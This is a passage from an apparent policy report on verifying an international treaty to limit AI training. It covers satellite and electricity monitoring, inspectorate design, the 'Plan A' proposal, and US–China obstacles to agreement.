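Public and commercial sources avoid many of these problems because the agency knows how it got the material and can usually show it to the accused state without a supplier's permission.

Satellite pictures are the best established example. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025 and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2014 the IAEA had contracts with about 20 image providers. It uses the images to check what states declare and to plan visits. An AI agency could do the same for large data centres, and could buy a new image from a different company if it doubted the one a government had sent.

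Electricity data could extend the search to smaller sites. Most businesses use much more power when open than when closed, whereas a cluster training an AI model runs around the clock. Parshall compares each building's average use with its peak. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six typically stayed above 90% of their peak. In a model representing 492,000 such buildings across the United States, about eight did.

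Those two results imply very different numbers of false alarms. If the rate among the measured buildings held nationally, about 3,700 innocent buildings would look suspicious. If the model is right, there would be few enough for inspectors to visit them all in a few days. The measured buildings were not a representative sample, which favours the model, but a model may miss unusual buildings that exist.

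Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates used roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The provincial company, BC Hydro, compared the power it sent down its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

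A careful operator could hide the chips behind a larger customer's meter. Parshall assumes that this host would need to use at least five times as much power as the cluster, or about 128 kilowatts for 16 chips. Meter data alone would not reveal such a cluster, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need to make roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency makes. The 2025 drafts allow only 20 challenge inspections a year, so national inspectors would have to do nearly all of this work.

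Large projects would have fewer hiding places. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10^27 operations, completed within two years, would need about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, use enough power to conceal a load that size. About half of these sites rely on their own generators, so grid records alone would not show how much power they use.

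Parshall is mainly concerned with private groups that hide chips from their own government. If the government itself is hiding chips, its electricity company may supply false figures, and those figures would not be independent of the state's declaration. An agency could ask to install its own meters on the main power lines, but the state would have to agree.

Trade data has a similar strength and weakness. MIRI's appendix suggests comparing declared clusters with sales records from chipmakers and server companies, with international inspectors checking samples. Most of the companies it names, such as Nvidia and Dell, are American. Their records would help check China's declarations but would be less convincing about chips in the United States, because the US government could press the companies to alter the records. The records would be incomplete even for China, where the appendix estimates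 that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and one million H100 chips. Sales records would show who first bought those chips but not where they ended up.

Open sources can also repeat one another. Ten news sites that carry the same leak count as one source, but a database that collected all ten could make the claim look well supported. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns of fake information generated by AI and of manipulated satellite images. A picture the agency orders directly from a satellite company is safer than one it finds online. Scher expects open sources to help mainly in catching people who break the rules openly. For covert projects, the most useful public evidence may be a picture or shipping record that supports one detail of a secret report.

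### The case for acting on less

Under a strict corroboration rule, a project may finish while the agency looks for a second source. By MIRI's figures, 10,000 H100 chips could exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, and 100,000 could do it in less than three. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state up to ten days to answer questions. MIRI's proposal shortens this to five days, though MIRI thinks even that may be too long.

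A training run can exceed the limit without producing superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the limit allows, and MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins. A run 1,000 times larger than the limit would keep 100,000 chips busy for about 117 days, even at full speed. A site with that many chips would draw about 130 megawatts, so satellites would probably have detected it already. A site with 100 chips is much harder to confirm, but it would need the same 117 days to reach the limit. In both cases the agency would have weeks to check a tip that arrived early.

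The argument for acting quickly is stronger when a tip arrives late, and would also become stronger if better algorithms reduced the computing that a dangerous model needs. MIRI cites an estimate that this amount has been falling by a factor of three each year, though the agreement would ban much of the research behind the decline. Operators may also delete their records while the agency waits.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If p is the probability that the suspicion is true, acting makes sense when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C), where C is the harm of acting against an innocent site and B is the harm that acting against a guilty one would prevent. Suppose missing a hidden data centre is nine times as bad as inspecting an innocent building. The agency should then inspect whenever the probability is above 10%, and the single report in the example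 would be enough.

Applied to military strikes, the same formula can justify attacking on almost no evidence. A government that thought superintelligence 1,000 times worse than a mistaken strike would attack at a probability of 0.1%. In the example, it would bomb the building before anyone had reported it. The formula is wrong here because it compares a strike with doing nothing. If inspectors could enter the next day, a strike would prevent only the harm the project could do in that day, which is usually very little. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could also start a war that did far more harm than the formula accounts for.

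The case for speed therefore supports a low standard of corroboration for questions and inspections much better than it does for force. MIRI hopes its short deadlines will persuade states to wait for the council before taking Protective Actions, but concedes that no agreement can stop a state that believes its security is at stake. The exception for "time-sensitive situations" makes states less likely to wait, because a government could describe almost any AI project as time-sensitive. The drafters could limit the exception to cases where the accused state has refused an inspection or the project would finish before inspectors could arrive.

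## Who would inspect, and would the powers consent? Proposals of 2026

A few lines would fill the gaps in the 2025 drafts. A charter could state that the agency has no intelligence service and that its staff may not secretly direct anyone to collect information. It could also forbid the agency to disclose a member state's submission without that state's consent, or to declare a violation based on uncorroborated intelligence. The main proposals of 2026 do not appear to include any of these limits. They mostly deal with who should inspect, what equipment could do part of the work, and how the United States and China might come to agree.

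Some of the year's contributions are general appeals. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, wants Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime. When world leaders at the UN called in September for restraint in the race to superintelligence, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions. The lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

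### Inspectors from an agency or from a rival

In the essay *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) write that researchers who borrow from nuclear inspection often mix two traditions. In one, the IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In the other, states that have agreed to limit their weapons check one another.

Mutual checking can be very intrusive. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk inspections lasted 13 years. Inspectors on both sides openly worked for their own governments, so secret ties to a foreign government were not a concern.

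In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari counted how often treaties had the parties inspect each other and how often an institution supplied the inspectors. The study grew out of a two-day workshop in April 2026 and uses a database, kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and an institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In multilateral treaties, institutions supplied them in 47.4%.

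This precedent for an international inspectorate is not as strong as Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider it, because slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use an institution's inspectors. The numbers are also small. The percentages fit 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones using such inspectors, and several mechanisms can come from the same treaty.

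The practical argument for a single agency is better. Fifty states all inspecting one another would need 2,450 separate arrangements, whereas a single agency would need 50. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect governments to find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Iran has dismissed the IAEA's findings anyway, but it could have dismissed a report by American inspectors more easily.

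Who inspects may depend on whom the agreement is meant to restrain. IAEA safeguards bear most heavily on states without nuclear weapons, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that those states have long contested this asymmetry. The most important countries for an AI agency to inspect would be the United States and China, which would have to accept the kind of inspection that nuclear powers have mostly arranged for others. The chemical weapons treaty applies to both countries on the same terms as other states, but the 1998 US law implementing it lets the President refuse an inspection.

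### Alarms in place of accusations

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that resembles the OPCW in its institutions and the nuclear test ban's monitoring system in its technology. It would have three layers:

1. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and patterns in the use of cloud services, along with readings that operators volunteer.
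2. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or a member state's request, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.
3. Certain anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another.

The first layer follows from another pattern in the treaties, in which institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did. The test ban treaty's monitoring network, for example, has 337 facilities.

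The automatic trigger is the most original part of the design. Suppose a building declared as a warehouse draws a steady 30 megawatts, and export records show that thousands of AI chips went to a company next door. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a government would have to request the inspection and risk retaliation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments have historically not made such requests when a great power backs the suspected state. With an automatic trigger, the readings would prompt an inspection without a government's request. No supplier of intelligence would have to expose an informant or reveal what its satellites can detect.

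The trigger would still need a threshold, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say remains to be calibrated. A cheating state can stay just below a published threshold, but if the agency keeps it secret, an innocent state cannot tell whether an alarm was genuine or invented by someone at the agency. The number of false alarms is also hard to predict, as Parshall's widely differing estimates for American buildings showed.

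The inspected state would supply much of the data and could falsify it or stop providing it. A cluster of 16 chips might never set off an alarm, so the agency would still need tips about such sites. The network would also produce data that must be kept secret, because patterns in cloud use could reveal which companies or ministries rely on AI, and when.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect countries to keep doing some of the monitoring themselves, and suggest that an AI treaty forbid obstructing national technical means. They consider this new for a multilateral treaty because all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference are in bilateral treaties, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is multilateral and has such a clause. The database may classify that clause differently, but drafters of an AI treaty could still copy it. The paper also finds that all seven bans on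 concealment are in bilateral treaties, which is consistent with the test ban treaty, since it has no such ban.

### Who could do the job

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that judging what an AI model can do requires an inspector as capable as the organisation under inspection. By contrast, an inspector can weigh uranium without being able to build a bomb. The same chips can train a medical model or one for cyberattacks, so AI inspectors would sometimes have to judge how dangerous a capability is, as well as check for forbidden objects.

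People with these skills are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at $80,000 to $130,000 for IAEA and OPCW inspectors and $500,000 to $3 million for senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers. The OPCW, which has about 100 inspectors, also loses experience because it limits their service to seven years.

Higher pay alone could solve part of this. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, compared with $8 million to $13 million at present rates. This is little compared with the cost of a large data centre, but such salaries would not fit the pay scales of most international organisations. A cheaper agency would be tempted to borrow staff from governments, as UNSCOM did, or from AI companies. An engineer on loan from an AI company could take a competitor's methods back to their employer, even with no spy agency involved.

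The agency would also have to revise its inspection rules often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons treaty's procedures have largely held since 1997. Agreeing to let inspectors count chips does not commit a government to letting them test models two years later. The government would have to either consent to each revision, which would give it repeated chances to refuse, or accept in advance whatever the agency decides.

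### What Plan A would open to inspection

The most ambitious proposal of the year is "Plan A", a scenario published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* and meant mainly as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040 rather than race to build it. The plan relies on openness. AI companies would make all their research public, and dozens of them around the world would catch up with the leaders. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan at its most basic as an arms control deal, which would let both countries take their time without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

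Both governments would know where the AI chips were. Most chips would run finished models for users (inference), and inspectors would check that these chips were not secretly training new models. The plan proposes combining several verification methods, which differ greatly in what they would reveal.

| Method | How it would hinder secret training | What the other side might learn |
|---|---|---|
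| Slow the connections between racks of chips | Racks could not exchange the large updates that training normally needs | Little beyond the layout of the building |
| Wipe the racks' memory regularly | Partly trained models would be lost | Little |
| Tap the network and rerun samples of the work | Work that did not match the declared program would show up | Algorithms, and users' questions and answers |
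| Ask for zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a calculation without revealing its secret inputs | As above | Only that the claim is true, but the proofs are still very slow to produce |

A rough calculation shows why slow connections would help. An update to a model with a trillion parameters is about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A rack would need nearly 28 hours to send it at 10 megabytes per second, but the text that users exchange with a model would still get through easily. A determined developer could use training methods that exchange updates less often or compress them, so inspectors would probably want more than one check.

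Rerunning samples is more informative but also more dangerous to the host, because the inspecting side's computers must receive the host's data. Suppose shielding limits hidden transmissions from those computers to 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but sending out a one-page description of a new training method (roughly 2,000 characters) would take 16 seconds.

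Plan A reduces that risk because it would require companies to publish their training methods anyway. The risk would return if the two governments accepted the inspections but kept more of the research secret, which seems a likely compromise.

Even full openness about declared work would not rule out hidden chips. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the plan's estimate that a well-run Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. By MIRI's figures, that many chips working together at full speed could reach the training limit in its draft agreement in about 11 minutes.

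The word "unambiguous" matters because American intelligence might well have reports of missing chips, but perhaps none that it could confirm or show to anyone else. An accusation based on such reports would raise the same problems of corroboration and disclosure that the IAEA faced in Iran.

### Whether inspections would become spying

Supporters sometimes call this kind of verification "trustless". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains the term as meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the two governments would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections to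 collect intelligence.

UNSCOM's history supports this last objection, although the Votkinsk inspections suggest that rivals can sometimes accept the risk. But the inspectors at Votkinsk only had to check at the factory gate that no banned missile came out, while inspectors in a data centre could learn about research, customers, military work and physical security.

One possible answer is to let software do more of the inspecting. As Lawfare points out, both sides can read the code beforehand and confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the check requires. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated such an approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

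This would narrow what each government has to trust, but it would not fully answer Friedman's objection, because governments would still have to trust the chips and the people who install them. The demonstration also involved organisations that wanted to cooperate, and a test between two rival militaries would be harder.

Plan A deliberately exposes the location of the two countries' AI chips, which other proposals try to protect. It aims for "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's chips but would lose its own by doing so. According to Friedman, the plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Harack and colleagues treat the location of a state's chips as a secret that verification unfortunately reveals, whereas in Plan A knowing the location helps deter cheating.

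Friedman doubts that this would be stable. Nuclear deterrence works partly because some weapons would survive a first strike, but these data centres would be valuable and exposed. In a crisis, a government might attack first, seize the sites or destroy chips because of a false alarm. Iran wants assurances against further attacks before it readmits inspectors, and Beijing and Washington would be unlikely to ask for less.

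Governments could also use the equipment to monitor their own citizens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that taps would give governments readable text from almost everything people do with AI. Plan A provides for some services that keep no record of users' requests. The critique reports that fully protected services could use at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a second tier with weaker guarantees could use 100 million, and services without this protection could use up to 100 billion.

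One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger protected share. The author also argued that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. But this compares the plan with other bad outcomes, and it leaves open who would stop the two governments from dropping the privacy rules once they had installed the taps. Astral Codex Ten's defence of tracking chips' locations does not resolve the privacy concern either, because reading what passes through the chips is far more intrusive.

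### Who decides what is dangerous

Plan A has detailed methods for seeing what a rival is doing, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* finds almost nothing in it on how the governments would settle a disagreement about what they see. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities while people are using it. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

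The critique argues that governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way. It contrasts Plan A with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows what the other would see. There is no equally clear signal that an AI project has become dangerous. A government would have to decide whether to destroy its rival's data centres, and lose its own, on the advice of experts who disagreed.

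The same Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen to let governments make these decisions case by case. The author thought openness combined with mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present situation, and invited critics to suggest something better. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers no agreement, but it will not reassure an official who has to explain to a president what happens after inspectors report something alarming.

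MIRI's draft has a decision procedure, but it requires consensus between the United States and China, so either can block a finding. According to the critique, this kind of problem is probably hard to avoid. Any rule that one power could accept might give it an advantage that the other would refuse. If other countries held the deciding vote, both powers might reject the result.

### Why the powers might refuse

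International inspectors depend on states' consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that an AI agency will have no more power than the IAEA to enforce its rules on its own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that the Additional Protocol is voluntary, so the states of most concern can refuse the IAEA's most intrusive inspections. Based on the history of nuclear verification, Panda thinks domestic and international politics will be a greater obstacle than technology.

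Friedman accepts that both powers could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but denies that a shared fear is enough for a deal. The two governments would still have to agree on who keeps the technological lead, who sees the research and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

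This is also a problem for Miotti's argument that no country has an interest in AI that could destroy humanity. Each government could agree and still believe that its own project was safe, or that the other government would use a halt to overtake it.

China may not think it needs such a deal. Plan A assumes that Chinese leaders will come to fear falling behind, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates that China is only about eight months behind in AI, and lists many industries in which it leads, including batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity. The Plan A author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but noted that the United States would then have more. The same author expected the two sides to disagree only modestly about whether China would catch up, since neither was confident.

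Friedman's second reason for Chinese reluctance is that the Communist Party might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under its own control to stronger AI that required foreign auditors. In the United States, the President could not order the inspections alone. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property rights, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Plan A would also need cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others with interests of their own, because it seeks declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99% of the world's AI computing power.

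Friedman reports that even the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They put the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. Together, these estimates imply about a 2% to 8% chance of a deal that lasts ten years in good condition. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, argues that the breakdown of the deal is a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project.

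A rule on intelligence work that helps inspectors find a few more hidden chips could therefore do more harm than good if it also convinces one side that the agreement is a cover for spying.

Governments and companies would also have to give up more if they made an agreement before verification equipment was ready. A treaty to pause training would then probably mean shutting data centres down, according to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. Governments and companies would lose the use of their machines until the equipment allowed the data centres to reopen. But a closed data centre is easier to inspect without learning its secrets, since a power meter can show that the chips are off.

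### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The Chinese government has shown interest in international AI institutions. A statement from the chair of its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 backed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). It also called for work on open-source development, data security and risk management. A government can support all of these without allowing foreign inspectors into its data centres.

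In the Brookings discussion *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Wyckoff (2026) describes a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. Meanwhile, the UN was developing its own forum, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Competing bodies could make intelligence harder to share. If each power favoured a different organisation, governments would send their tips to the one they trusted, and neither organisation would have all the intelligence.

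The two governments moved closer on AI in the autumn, though not on inspection. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

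US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even if both leaders meant it, an outside inspector would find it very hard to check who had made a military decision.

Neither government has publicly agreed to let the other, or an international agency, inspect its data centres. An incident channel is much more limited than inspection because each side decides what to report, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the consultative commission they set up in 1972. An intelligence service that has found something suspicious could still use the channel to ask about it before making an accusation.

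### Agreements that ask for less

Friedman's alternative to Plan A begins with small obligations that either side could reverse. The two countries could notify each other about certain activities, allow managed access to declared civilian clusters, set up crisis hotlines and jointly test models for particular catastrophic capabilities. Third parties would help settle disputes, and either government could withdraw after a fixed period. This would expose far fewer secrets than monitoring nearly all of the world's AI chips. It would also leave out military and undeclared sites, which each side would most want to see.

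The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. This would create an option for later without requiring either government to accept inspections now. Panda and McKeon also want technical work to start even if an agreement looks unlikely, and they propose an exchange of verification experts. American and Soviet specialists tested methods together in the Joint Verification Experiments, the first of them at the Nevada Test Site.

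*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses another model, which needs no treaty: the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. In a similar system for AI, reviewers could check, without entering data centres, whether a country tracks its chips properly. But they would mostly find weak laws and careless officials, and would be unlikely to catch a government that was hiding chips itself.

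Among the more demanding measures, Scher lists international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. Scher also suggests that leaders publicly declare work on a covert AI project to be a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. The declaration would not verify anything in the usual sense, but rivals could see it, and neither government would have to reveal any secrets. An engineer ordered to join such a project could cite the declaration when refusing or reporting the order.
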